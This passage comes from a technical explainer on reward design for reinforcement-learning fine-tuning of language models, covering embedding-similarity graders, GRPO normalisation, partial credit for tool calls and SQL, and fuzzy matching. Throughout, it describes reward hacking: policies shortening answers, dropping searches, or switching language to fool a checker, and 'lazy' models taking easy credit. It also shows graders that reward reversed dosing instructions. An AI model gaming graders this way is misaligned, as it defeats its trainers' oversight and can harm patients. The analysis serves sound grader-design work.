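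Frias also tested a component closer to a training grader, an evaluator in LlamaIndex, which is an open-source toolkit for building applications on language models. The evaluator accepts an answer as correct if its cosine similarity with the reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's texts, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

### Separating wording from meaning

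People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word, but change nearly every word when they restate it. Frias measured word overlap by dividing the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. Reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. A test built from such pairs cannot show whether an encoder is responding to meaning or to wording.

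Frias therefore built a set in which every original has four variants, one for each combination of meaning and wording. The ibuprofen reference, "do not give ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease", could have these:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same instruction** | never give ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease | people whose kidneys are damaged should avoid ibuprofen |
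| **Opposite instruction** | give ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease | people whose kidneys are damaged can safely take ibuprofen |

The set has 80 pairs, four for each of 20 originals. Ten originals test whether two hypotheses are the same, and ten test whether a rewrite keeps a constraint. Frias ran nine encoder configurations on both tasks. The everyday comparison is between a reversal worded like the original and a restatement worded differently. In 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, every such reversal scored higher than every such restatement, giving an AUROC of zero. In the other five, the AUROC was at most 0.040.

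The encoders did much better when pairs were compared within one column, which holds the wording roughly constant. Their AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. In distinguishing a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared most of the original's words, the two best encoders, bge and mxbai, reached 0.90 and 0.895 on the first task and 0.79 and 0.82 on the second. These embeddings therefore contain some information about whether an instruction has been reversed. The audited guard's encoder remained close to chance.

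A single threshold loses most of this information, because the best threshold depends on how much wording the two texts share. The best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between similarly and differently worded pairs, with a median difference of 0.264. Frias also tested five thresholds from existing software, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, with every encoder and task. The highest balanced accuracy was 0.700 and the median was 0.525.

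Three repairs failed on the separately written texts. Replacing the guard's encoder with mxbai gave a balanced accuracy of 0.433. Frias also used the two-by-two set to fit a formula that combined the cosine with word overlap. It scored 0.750 on the guard's first set of texts but only 0.533 on the second, separately written set. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, fell from an AUROC of 0.831 to 0.533. The formula probably failed because the link between wording and meaning is unstable. Faithful rewrites had a word overlap with their originals of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second.

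The study is small. Each cell of the two-by-two design has only ten pairs per task, one person assigned the labels, and one language model generated the texts, which are all short instructions in a similar style. The 95% confidence interval for bge's 0.90 is 0.73 to 1.00. The finding that the guard fails is less affected by this uncertainty, since no edit came near the guard's threshold, but Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end.

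### Encoders retrained to notice negation

If the information is partly there, training might strengthen it. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negations and two hedged versions for each of about 31,000 sentences. They then created HedgeMPNet by training MPNet, a widely used encoder, to place each sentence nearer to its hedged versions ("I will probably go to school") than to its negations.

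| Test | MPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking two documents for two contrasting queries (chance: 25) | 8.10 | 40.56 |
| Average of four negation tests | 32.13 | 54.17 |
| Retrieval | 43.10 | 35.75 |
| Clustering | 43.69 | 36.88 |
| Average of 56 general tests | 58.79 | 57.14 |

The losses in retrieval and clustering would matter little for a grader, because the answers it compares are nearly always on the same topic. The treatment of hedging is a bigger concern, because the training moves the embeddings of sentences with "probably" or "reportedly" closer to those of the same statements without the hedge. It might therefore not help with errors involving "must" and "should", where Frias's guard did worst.

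Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and reweights its output. For each position in the embedding, Cao calculates its average contribution to scoring a paraphrase above a negation, and gives the most helpful positions exponentially more weight. In the three-number example, tripling the third number lowers Output A's cosine from 0.952 to 0.64 and raises Output B's from 0.939 to 0.949. Cao reports significant gains on simple and complex negation tasks, and recommends keeping the original weights for other uses. Neither Cao nor Truong and colleagues trained a policy on the improved scores.

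### From a threshold to a training signal

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt instead of using a threshold, but embedding similarity can still rank a wrong answer above a correct one. A group of sampled answers can easily include a close copy of the reference with one wrong word and a correct answer in different words. In Frias's diagonal comparison, which pairs answers like these, the copy with the reversed meaning nearly always scored higher.

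GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so a narrow range of scores offers no protection. Suppose four answers have cosines of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. The mean is 0.915 and the standard deviation is about 0.0112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 would give the same advantages. If three faithful rewrites scored 0.87, 0.90 and 0.93 and a reversal scored 0.96, all within the ranges Frias observed, the reversal would receive the +1.34. With only two answers, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, so a gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 0.5.

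Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage. In their derivation, the size of the update is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the update magnifies score differences more when the scores are closer together. Their evidence comes from image generation, where one reward model's scores kept rising during training while the pictures became unnaturally dark. Training with another reward model produced oversaturated colours.

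They replaced the scores with win rates. A second model compares the images in pairs, and each image's reward is the share of its own comparisons that it wins. They credit part of the improvement to the wider spread of win rates, but the spread alone can't explain it, because four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give the same advantages as the four cosines. The method helps mainly if the second model orders the images better than the scores did.

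Rescaling the cosine has the same limitation. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the advantage within a group is an increasing linear function of the reward. Subtracting 0.9 from every score and multiplying by ten therefore changes nothing if the cosine is the whole reward. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes alongside the original, does not divide by the standard deviation. The four advantages would then run from −0.015 to +0.015, and groups with a narrow range of scores would have less influence than groups with a wide range. The order would stay the same, so training would still reinforce a reversal most if it had the highest cosine.

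Magnification is harmless, even useful, when the order of scores within the band reflects quality. Training runs with cosine rewards give some idea of how often that happens.

### What models learned from cosine rewards

The most favourable result comes from *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni et al., 2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. Training used GRPO for 1,000 steps, with six sampled answers per question. The reward was the sum of four terms: similarity between the explanation and a tutor's explanation, a correct final answer, the required format, and a non-empty reasoning section. The study varied the similarity term and kept the other three. Three language models then compared the explanations in pairs, which gave each version an Elo rating.

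| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding cosine | 1554 |
| Embedding cosine and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| Language model as judge | 1481 |
| None (baseline model) | 1467 |

Cosine's 47-point lead over ROUGE-L corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. The two were practically equal in a separate comparison of accuracy on reasoning questions, at 0.581 and 0.580. The separate term for the final answer would have discouraged the model from picking the wrong option, whatever the cosine term rewarded. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity reward "could still be gamed in unforeseen ways".

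Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, 2026) used a cosine-similarity reward to teach a 4-billion-parameter model Tibetan. They first trained it on 5,000 examples by next-word prediction, then ran GRPO on the rest. In translation between Tibetan and Chinese, cosine similarity rose from 0.559 to 0.716. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, also rose from 0.395 to 0.452, suggesting that the model was not merely exploiting the encoder.

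Next-word training on all the data did even better on translation, with a BLEU of 0.601. GPT-5.2 preferred its translations in 59.2% of comparisons, against 33.5% for the cosine-trained model. For headlines, GPT-5.2 preferred the cosine-trained model, by 51.2% to 35.1%. The cosine-trained model also kept more of its Chinese reading ability after translation training. Cosine similarity may therefore suit tasks with many acceptable answers better than tasks where the reference is close to the only good one.

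Zhang and colleagues expected the policy to game their encoder by mixing languages, because a multilingual encoder can give a Chinese phrase nearly the same embedding as its Tibetan translation. They added a reward for staying in one language. In a run that combined BLEU and cosine similarity without this reward, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. But gaming should have raised the cosine similarity, and it was 0.231, well below its level before GRPO, so the run looks more like a training failure than a successful exploit.

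Other projects use cosine similarity only alongside a check on the answer. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) uses embeddings to align a model's reasoning, sentence by sentence, with a reference, and adds the result to an exact-match reward. Accuracy improved on all six sets of medical image questions. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained a model to summarise a group's opinion despite planted instructions in the input. The cosine term compares the summary with one written without the attack, and a binary term checks whether the summary sides with the majority. The binary term covers the distinction between "should" and "should not", which cosine similarity may miss. The training does not show how much the cosine term contributed.

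The plainest case of gaming involves a reward that compares text with images rather than with other text. The CLIP model embeds images and captions in a shared space, so the cosine similarity between the two can serve as a reward without a reference caption. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), a captioning model trained this way described parked planes and then continued "fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Adding a reward for grammar largely removed the repetition and raised CIDEr, a word-overlap score for captions, by about 60 points. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) showed the same problem with CLIP-style rewards by counting repeated word sequences in captions. For agents that follow instructions, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that cosine rewards can give credit for half-finished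 tasks and for steps in the wrong order.

There is little direct evidence that a language model has gamed the cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings. The most closely related measure is BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word. Using it as a reward lowered GPT-4's ratings of Li's instruction-trained models but improved Chang's base model. Neither Pappone and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report a test for reversed instructions, changed numbers or swapped names. Their automatic judges could have detected such errors, but an average preference would not reveal errors that were rare.

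### Subtracting a baseline

Unrelated explanations of exam questions already have high cosines with one another. Pappone and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each answer's similarity to a typical text:

$$R = 4\left[\cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{gt}}) - \cos(v_{\text{gen}}, v_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here v_gen is the embedding of the model's explanation, v_gt is the embedding of the tutor's, and v_ref is the average embedding of a random sample from the dataset. Unlike a fixed offset, the subtracted term varies between answers, so it can change their ranking. A vague explanation with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the tutor's text and 0.85 to the average text earns 0.20, while a more specific one with similarities of 0.88 and 0.70 earns 0.72. This should discourage stock phrases, but it does little about negation. "Give ibuprofen" and "do not give ibuprofen" are probably about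 equally close to the average text, so the subtraction lowers both scores by about the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues instead set every cosine below a threshold to zero and stretched the rest linearly to fill the range from 0 to 1. This keeps answers above the threshold in the same order. But stretching gives the cosine more weight relative to the other terms in a combined reward, as does the factor of 4 in Pappone's formula.

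### Entailment and fact-level checks

An entailment model classifies whether one text supports a second, contradicts it or does neither. In principle it should catch all four kinds of error, but accuracy varies widely between models. On a medical entailment test, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting*, measured accuracy of 27.0% for a common off-the-shelf model, 59.9% for GPT-4 and 89.8% for BioFinder, a model they had trained partly for this purpose.

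A checker's accuracy on a fixed test does not show how it behaves as a reward. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical texts and answer questions, and tried four checkers that compared its claims with the evidence it had found. Each claim scored +1 if the checker judged it supported, 0 if neutral and −1.5 if contradicted, multiplied by the checker's confidence. The reward for a correct answer was then multiplied by 1 + φ, where φ is the average of these scores.

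One checker, a medical language model whose verdicts were read from its word probabilities, classified at least 97% of claims as neutral. This made φ almost always zero, so the checker provided almost no training signal. Much of the problem came from a setting that cut the evidence to a sentence or two. Allowing longer passages raised the share of claims classified as supported from 0% to 35.7%.

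GPT-4o-mini gave a much stronger signal, but the policy gamed it by shortening its answers from an average of 394 characters to 130. Shorter answers could score higher because, at full confidence, one supported claim gives φ = 1, while two supported claims and one contradicted claim give φ = 0.17. After Ji and colleagues penalised short answers, the policy stopped searching on 98% of questions. They then added a bonus for searching, and answers became shorter again. Later, under limits on the number of searches, the policy began answering in Chinese, which the English-language checker could not assess properly.

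Ji and colleagues recommend a third checker, a small classifier trained on medical entailment, which labeled 54% of claims as supported and did not set off this sequence. The policy trained with it had the highest BERTScore of the four, 0.600, compared with 0.591 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.538 for the untrained model. But the policy whose checker contributed nothing scored 0.599, so the classifier's verdicts can hardly explain the improvement. Ji and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and BERTScore is an embedding metric that may not detect a reversed instruction.

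A more detailed alternative is to extract the facts and compare them one by one. *Kongzi* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Chinese history. Its grader extracts people, places, dates and the relations among them from an answer and compares them with an expert-checked set. It penalises missing entities and reversed relations, so it addresses swapped names directly. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's historical-accuracy ratings from three language-model judges rose by 7.5 to 12.1 points out of 100. Yang and colleagues did not train a version without the factual term, so other parts of the reward may have contributed to the gain.

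Fact-level comparison can have the same weakness if it matches facts through embeddings, as Yang and colleagues suggest, because the embeddings could again place "ordered" close to "forbade". The grader also has to penalise surplus and repeated facts, since the critic that Wang and colleagues trained learned to exploit both.

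## When partial credit speeds learning and when it changes the best answer

Partial credit is any reward above zero for an answer that is not fully correct. A grader that checks facts one by one, for instance, can score an answer with four correct facts out of five above an answer with none. Partial credit lets a model learn from tasks it almost never completes, but it can also make an incomplete answer the model's best option. For example, Ji and colleagues trained a policy that learned to shorten its answers.

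### Groups without a success

If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a prompt, the chance that a group of G answers contains no success is

$$(1-p)^G$$

With a 1% success rate and 16 answers per group, every answer fails in 85% of groups (0.99¹⁶), and the model learns nothing from those groups with a pass-or-fail grader. The share falls to 19% at a success rate of 10% and to 3% at 20%, so the problem mainly affects hard tasks and the early part of training.

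The remaining 15% of groups have a strong effect, because a lone success among 16 answers has an advantage of +3.87. Pass-or-fail training can therefore still work at a 1% success rate, but it needs about 108 answers on average to produce one group that changes the model. A model can also average 1% by succeeding 20% of the time on one prompt in twenty and never on the others, in which case it can learn steadily from the easier prompts.

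OpenAI advises customers to "produce a smooth score". Its sample instructions for a model judge assign 1 to an exact match with the reference, 0.5 to an answer somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 to anything else.

Even a little partial credit has a large effect in a group where every answer fails. If two of four answers come closer and earn 0.2 each, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so those two get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, the same as if two answers had passed. Once an answer succeeds, the size of the credit matters. With rewards of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, each near miss has an advantage of −0.39, so training makes near misses less likely. With rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, that advantage is +0.49, so training makes them more likely, along with the correct answer.

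### When a safe answer beats an attempt

Suppose a hospital's model has to recommend a dose. The grader gives 1 for the right dose, 0.3 for the right drug with the wrong dose, and 0.6 for correct general advice that names no dose. If the model has a 0.4 chance of getting the dose right and otherwise still names the right drug, an attempt earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. General advice always earns 0.6, so it is the better choice under this grader.

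More generally, let R be the reward for a full answer, m the average reward for a miss and h the reward for the safe answer, with m below R. The safe answer wins when

$$h > pR + (1-p)m, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{h-m}{R-m}$$

In the example, the model scores higher on average by withholding the dose whenever its chance of giving the right one is below 43%. This may be what the hospital wants, since a wrong dose can be dangerous. Withholding is gaming only if the grader gives the general advice more credit than the hospital would.

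A low success rate makes partial credit more useful but the safe answer more attractive. At a 1% success rate, an attempt at the dose scores 0.307 on average, so a safe answer that gets more than 0.307 is the better choice. A pass-or-fail grader gives the safe answer zero, so an attempt never scores lower on average.

Training doesn't move straight to the option with the higher average reward. In a group of ten answers with two right doses, three wrong doses and five pieces of general advice, the advantages are +1.69 for each right dose, −1.20 for each wrong dose and +0.04 for each piece of advice. The update shifts the balance only slightly from doses to advice, but it strongly favours right doses over wrong ones. If the model can learn to tell them apart, its success rate may pass 43% before it stops naming doses. If its choice of dose is little better than a guess, it will probably settle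 on general advice.

Customers can lower the threshold by increasing the reward for the full answer. In the example, raising R from 1 to 3 lowers the threshold from 43% to 11%. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) describes a reward of this kind for database queries. A query that fails to run gets a negative reward, a partial answer gets credit in proportion to how much of the answer it retrieves, and an exact answer gets a much larger reward.

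### What the shaping theorem guarantees

Reward shaping means adding rewards to speed up learning. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. In one of its examples, a simulated cyclist earned a reward for moving towards its goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

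Their solution assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Moving away from the goal now costs what moving towards it earned, so riding in circles gains nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that rewards of this form leave the best policies unchanged in every task. For any other added reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state, they showed that some task exists in which it changes the best policy.

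For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each token is a move. Nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, according to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey. The extra rewards over an answer of T tokens then add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

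The starting state s₀ is the prompt, which is the same for every answer in the group. For the guarantee to hold, the potential at the end must also be the same for every answer, and designers normally set it to zero. A model might gain 0.3 for naming the right drug, but it loses that 0.3 when the answer ends. Every finished answer therefore receives the same total extra reward.

Partial credit from a hosted grader works differently, because the grader scores the finished answer and the model keeps the 0.3 or 0.6. This extra reward differs between answers, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. If it were the same for every answer, GRPO would remove it when subtracting the group's mean. Partial credit that satisfies the theorem therefore has no effect under GRPO with one score per finished answer. A method that rewards individual steps could use potentials to help the model learn which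 steps to take.

Credit outside the guarantee can be harmless. A model that could always identify the right dose would still give it, because 1 remains the highest score. The safe answer scores better on average only because the model can't reliably identify the right dose. But Yang, Jiang and colleagues warn that every added reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

### Partial credit for tool calls

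Many models can call tools, which are outside programs such as search engines or booking systems. The model writes the tool's name and a value for each of its parameters. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, gave credit for each part of a call that matched a reference:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

Here r_name measures the overlap between the tool names in the output and the reference, r_param does the same for parameter names, and r_value counts matching values. S_max is the highest possible total, so the reward runs from −3 to 3. Output in the correct format earns one more point.

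The researchers trained models on 4,000 examples with four answers per prompt and no KL penalty, then compared this reward with stricter versions. The table gives accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL V3), a standard test of tool use.

| Correctness reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.41 | 33.04 | 22.09 |
| Credit for each matching part | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
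| Names must match exactly, values scored separately | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
| All of a call's parameters must match | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| Everything must match | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

The most generous reward gave the best result for all three models, though its lead over the all-or-nothing reward was only 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-3B. On the smallest model, much of the 9.5-point gain came from declining to call tools that didn't fit the request, which the model did correctly 56% of the time with partial credit and 12% with the all-or-nothing reward. Llama declined about equally well with either reward, and its gain came from more accurate calls.

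Models trained with the full partial-credit reward also did better on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several facts and are scored only on the final answer. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 44.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 52.0% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, so these models learned more than how to earn credit for parts of a call.

However, the published formula can reward a call to the wrong tool as much as a call to the right tool with one wrong value. Suppose the correct call is to a tool that checks a dose, with ibuprofen, age 70 and kidney disease as its three parameter values. A call to that tool with the wrong age scores 4 out of 5, which becomes a reward of 1.8. A call to a tool that orders the drug, with all three parameters correct, also scores 4 out of 5, since only the tool's name is wrong. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) addressed this by giving 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 more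 if the parameter names are also right, and another 0.3 if the values are right too, so the call that orders the drug earns nothing.

The reward comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the *ToolRL* training data. Some runs used every prompt in each pass, while others selected prompts according to the model's current success rate. API-Bank is another test of tool use.

| Reward | API-Bank, all prompts | BFCL V3, all prompts | API-Bank, selected prompts | BFCL V3, selected prompts |
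|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 60.47 | 53.91 | 64.82 | 57.38 |
| *ToolRL* | 64.32 | 57.73 | 65.33 | 60.05 |
| *MATCH* | 66.67 | 59.62 | 72.19 | 62.87 |

With all prompts, the *MATCH* reward beat the *ToolRL* reward by only about 14 questions out of 600 on API-Bank, which could be chance. Selecting suitable prompts helped the all-or-nothing reward about as much as switching to the *ToolRL* reward. A customer who has too many groups without a success can therefore try easier prompts before adding partial credit.

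Neither reward fully protects against extra calls. *MATCH* does not penalize unmatched calls, and the *ToolRL* formula ignores repeated calls to the same tool. A policy could repeat a call with different values and receive credit for the best match, much as Lian's emotion model listed extra words. Neither study reports that a model did this.

Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026) included such a penalty in *STAR*. Their reward divides by the number of distinct calls across the output and the reference, so an output with three different calls earns only a third of the credit if the reference contains one of them. The reward scores text values with ROUGE-L and requires numbers to match exactly. They first trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one, then compared several rewards from that starting point. Their second test, ACEBench, requires calls in a different format from the training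 data.

| Reward | BFCL V3 | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 49.56 | 39.00 |
| All or nothing | 51.05 | 35.70 |
| *ToolRL* | 48.59 | 40.50 |
| SWiRL | 51.10 | 40.30 |
| *STAR* | 51.70 | 53.00 |

The *STAR* reward had a large advantage on ACEBench but almost none on BFCL V3, where the *ToolRL* reward did worse than the all-or-nothing reward. Ni and colleagues think strict matching penalizes calls that would have worked. In one of their examples, a call that left out an optional parameter got 0 from the all-or-nothing reward and 0.5 from theirs.

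They also give an example of a useless call that scored 1.0 under SWiRL, a rival reward that judges individual steps. The model had looked up San Francisco airport earlier in the conversation. When the user asked for the airport's code and number of runways, it called the lookup tool again instead of answering. SWiRL rewarded the call because it suited the question considered without the earlier conversation, while the *STAR* reward gave it 0 because the reference was a direct answer. Ni and colleagues say that models learn to make such calls under a reward like SWiRL, but they don't report how often it happened.

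The *STAR* reward would fail differently in the same conversation. It scores direct answers with ROUGE-L, so "The ICAO code for SFO is KSFO, and it has 3 runways" would earn 0.92, even though the number of runways in the reference answer is 4.

### Partial credit for database queries

In text-to-SQL, a model translates a question into SQL, the standard database query language. The usual reward is based on running the query and comparing its result with that of a reference query. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes this reward as highly sparse, and *Think2SQL* (2025) notes that smaller models often receive only zeros.

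Pourreza and colleagues (2025) added four kinds of partial credit in *Reasoning-SQL*. *Reward Blindness* (2026) describes the resulting reward as a weighted sum of five terms:

$$R = w_1 E + w_2 S + w_3 N + w_4 V + w_5 J$$

E measures whether the query's result is right, S whether it uses the right tables and columns, N how many n-grams it shares with the reference, V whether its syntax is valid, and J a language model's rating of it. Suppose the reference is `SELECT name FROM patients WHERE age > 65`. If a query has `<` instead of `>`, it returns the wrong patients, but its syntax is valid, it uses the right table and columns, and seven of its eight tokens match the reference. A correct query written differently could score lower on N than this wrong one.

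*Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler reward that gave 1 for the right result, 0.1 for a query that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 otherwise. Its model started from the same 14-billion-parameter model as *Reasoning-SQL*. It scored 66.49 on BIRD, a set of questions about realistic databases, and 87.20 on Spider, an older set, while *Reasoning-SQL* scored 64.21 and 81.43. But the *Reasoning-SQL* figures came from its own paper, and the two projects filtered their training data differently, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

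Yao and colleagues also tried other rewards in their system. None brought a significant improvement, and the more fine-grained ones made the models "lazy", meaning they settled for easy credit instead of correct queries. The inequality for safe answers predicts this behaviour, although Yao and colleagues give no figures for it. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) interprets the *Think2SQL* experiments differently and concludes that fine-grained rewards are important for difficult queries.

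*Reward Blindness* classifies Yao's reward as execution-only, but the reward's 0.1 for a query that runs is also partial credit. A trivial query that always runs earns that 0.1. If half of a model's wrong attempts fail to run, the trivial query earns more on average than a real attempt only when the real attempt's chance of success is below about 5%. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) gives 0.2 for a query that runs but returns the wrong result, which raises the threshold to 11%.

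Partial credit may have helped more with tool calls because of group size and starting ability. At a 20% success rate, 41% of groups of four answers contain no success, compared with 3% of groups of sixteen. Qian and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt from models that scored 19% to 33% on BFCL V3 before training. Yao and colleagues sampled sixteen, and their 14-billion-parameter model scored 61.5% on BIRD before training, so their runs needed partial credit less. No experiment has varied group size and partial credit together.

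### Credit that leads to the full answer

Partial credit is safest when each step that earns more credit is also a step towards the full answer, and when no low-effort answer earns most of the credit. The *MATCH* reward largely meets the first requirement for single calls, because a model that has the right tool and parameter names needs only the right values. With selected prompts, the API-Bank score was 64.15 with credit for the tool's name alone, 69.51 with credit for parameter names added, and 72.19 with credit for values added as well. Rewards for similarity to a reference often fail the first requirement, whether the grader compares words or compares characters, as in the SWE-RL project on software repair.

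Whether a low-effort answer gets most of the credit depends on the whole formula. *Think2SQL* measures the share of requested cells that a query returns, the share of returned cells that were requested, and how closely the two tables match in size. Suppose a question asks for ten names and the query returns a column of 1,000 names that includes those ten. The query scores 1 on the first measure and 0.01 on each of the others. It would get full marks if only the first measure counted, but 0.34 if all three were averaged equally.

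Customers can check for this before training by scoring a few low-effort answers to their own prompts, such as a vague reply, a copy of the question or, for a form, the most common value in each field. If one of them scores about as well as the model's real attempts, the reward gives the model little incentive to keep attempting the task. Partial credit also becomes less necessary as the model improves. With 16 answers per prompt and a 20% success rate on each, 97% of groups contain at least one success. A customer could then continue training with a pass-or-fail grader, which gives no credit for safe but incomplete answers.

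## Credit for near misses under fuzzy string matching

Word overlap is too coarse when the correct answer is a name, a date or a dose. "Gallstone ileus" and "gall stone ileus" name the same condition but share only one word. Fuzzy matching compares characters instead, so a small difference in spelling lowers the score only slightly, but so does a small difference that changes the date or the dose.

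Most fuzzy matching starts from edit distance. The best-known version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The basic measure in RapidFuzz, the open-source library behind the `fuzzy_match` metric, allows only insertions and deletions, so replacing a character costs two edits. If d is this distance and a and b are the lengths of the two strings, the normalised score is

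$$\text{ratio} = 1 - \frac{d}{a+b} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}}{a+b}$$

The second form is the ROUGE-L formula with lengths counted in characters, including spaces, instead of words, so the rule for padding also applies to single characters.

### Variants that ignore extra text or word order

The plain ratio counts every character in both strings. RapidFuzz also offers more lenient variants:

- `partial_ratio` finds the stretch of the longer string that best matches the shorter one, and ignores the rest.
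- `token_sort_ratio` puts the words of each string in alphabetical order before comparing them, so it ignores word order.
- `token_set_ratio` also ignores repeated words, and gives full marks if every word of one string occurs in the other.
- `WRatio` takes the highest of several of these scores, after scaling down the lenient ones.

OpenAI's sample Python grader uses `WRatio`, whose rules depend on the strings' relative lengths, according to RapidFuzz's source code (*fuzz_impl.hpp*). If the longer string is less than 1.5 times as long as the shorter one, `WRatio` returns the higher of the plain ratio and 0.95 times the better of the two token scores. At 1.5 times or more, it multiplies the partial ratio by 0.9 and gives at least 0.855 to any two strings that share a word. When one string is eight or more times as long as the other, those figures drop to 0.6 and 0.57.

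The table shows how three variants score answers against "do not give ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease". RapidFuzz reports scores out of 100, and OpenAI's sample divides them by 100.

| Output | Plain ratio | Token-set ratio | WRatio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reference without "do not" | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| B: people whose kidneys are damaged should avoid ibuprofen | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
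| C: the reference with "never" for "do not" | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| F: the reference, then the opposite instruction | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| G: the reference with its words in reverse order | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| "ibuprofen" | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

All three variants score A, which recommends the drug, above both correct answers. The plain ratio at least penalises the padded, reversed and one-word answers. `WRatio` gives "ibuprofen" alone 0.90, although a policy can copy that word from the question. `WRatio` also rewards length. Adding "and ask a doctor for advice" to the 55-character output B takes it past 1.5 times the reference's length, which raises its score from 0.58 to 0.86.

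Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft specifies which variant `fuzzy_match` uses. A customer can find out by scoring the word "ibuprofen" against the reference above. A score of 0.29 would point to the plain ratio and 0.90 to `WRatio`.

### When one character carries the meaning

A character ratio measures how much of a string is wrong, not how much the error matters. The scores below are plain ratios.

| Reference | Answer | Score | Difference |
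|---|---|---|---|
| gall stone ileus | gallstone ileus | 0.97 | Spelling only |
| John Smith | Jon Smith | 0.95 | Probably a misspelling |
| John Smith | Joan Smith | 0.90 | Probably another person |
| beta-thalassemia major | beta-thalassemia minor | 0.91 | Severe or mostly harmless disease |
| 2019-03-14 | 2019-03-15 | 0.90 | Wrong day |
| 2019-03-14 | 14 March 2019 | 0.35 | None |
| 5 mg | 50 mg | 0.89 | Ten times the dose |
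| 5 mg | 6 mg | 0.75 | A fifth more |

The tenfold overdose scores higher than the small one because it needs one insertion, while changing 5 to 6 needs a deletion and an insertion. The correct date in another format scores far below the wrong date in the expected format. Differences in capitalization can also lower a correct answer's score. RapidFuzz's introductory page, *Rapid fuzzy string matching in Python and C++ using the Levenshtein Distance*, compares "this is a word" with the same words in capitals and gets a `WRatio` of 0.21. OpenAI's sample avoids this by converting both strings to lower case first.

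A misspelt name is more useful than none, because someone searching a patient register for "Jon Smith" will probably find John Smith. A date that is one day off may be useful for estimating a patient's age but not for finding an appointment. A grader can measure how close two dates are by converting both to day numbers and scoring the difference. Ni and colleagues require an exact match for numbers, which would give "50 mg" no credit if the dose had its own numerical field.

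The effect on training depends on the other answers in the group. If every answer is either the right date or one digit off, rewards of 1 and 0.9 give the same advantages under GRPO as 1 and 0, so the near-miss credit does no harm. But suppose a group contains one right date, two dates one digit off, and one answer of "unknown", which scores 0. Training then reinforces each wrong date two-thirds as strongly as the right one, and makes the model much less likely to answer "unknown" when it can't read the date.

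### Scoring well without reading the input

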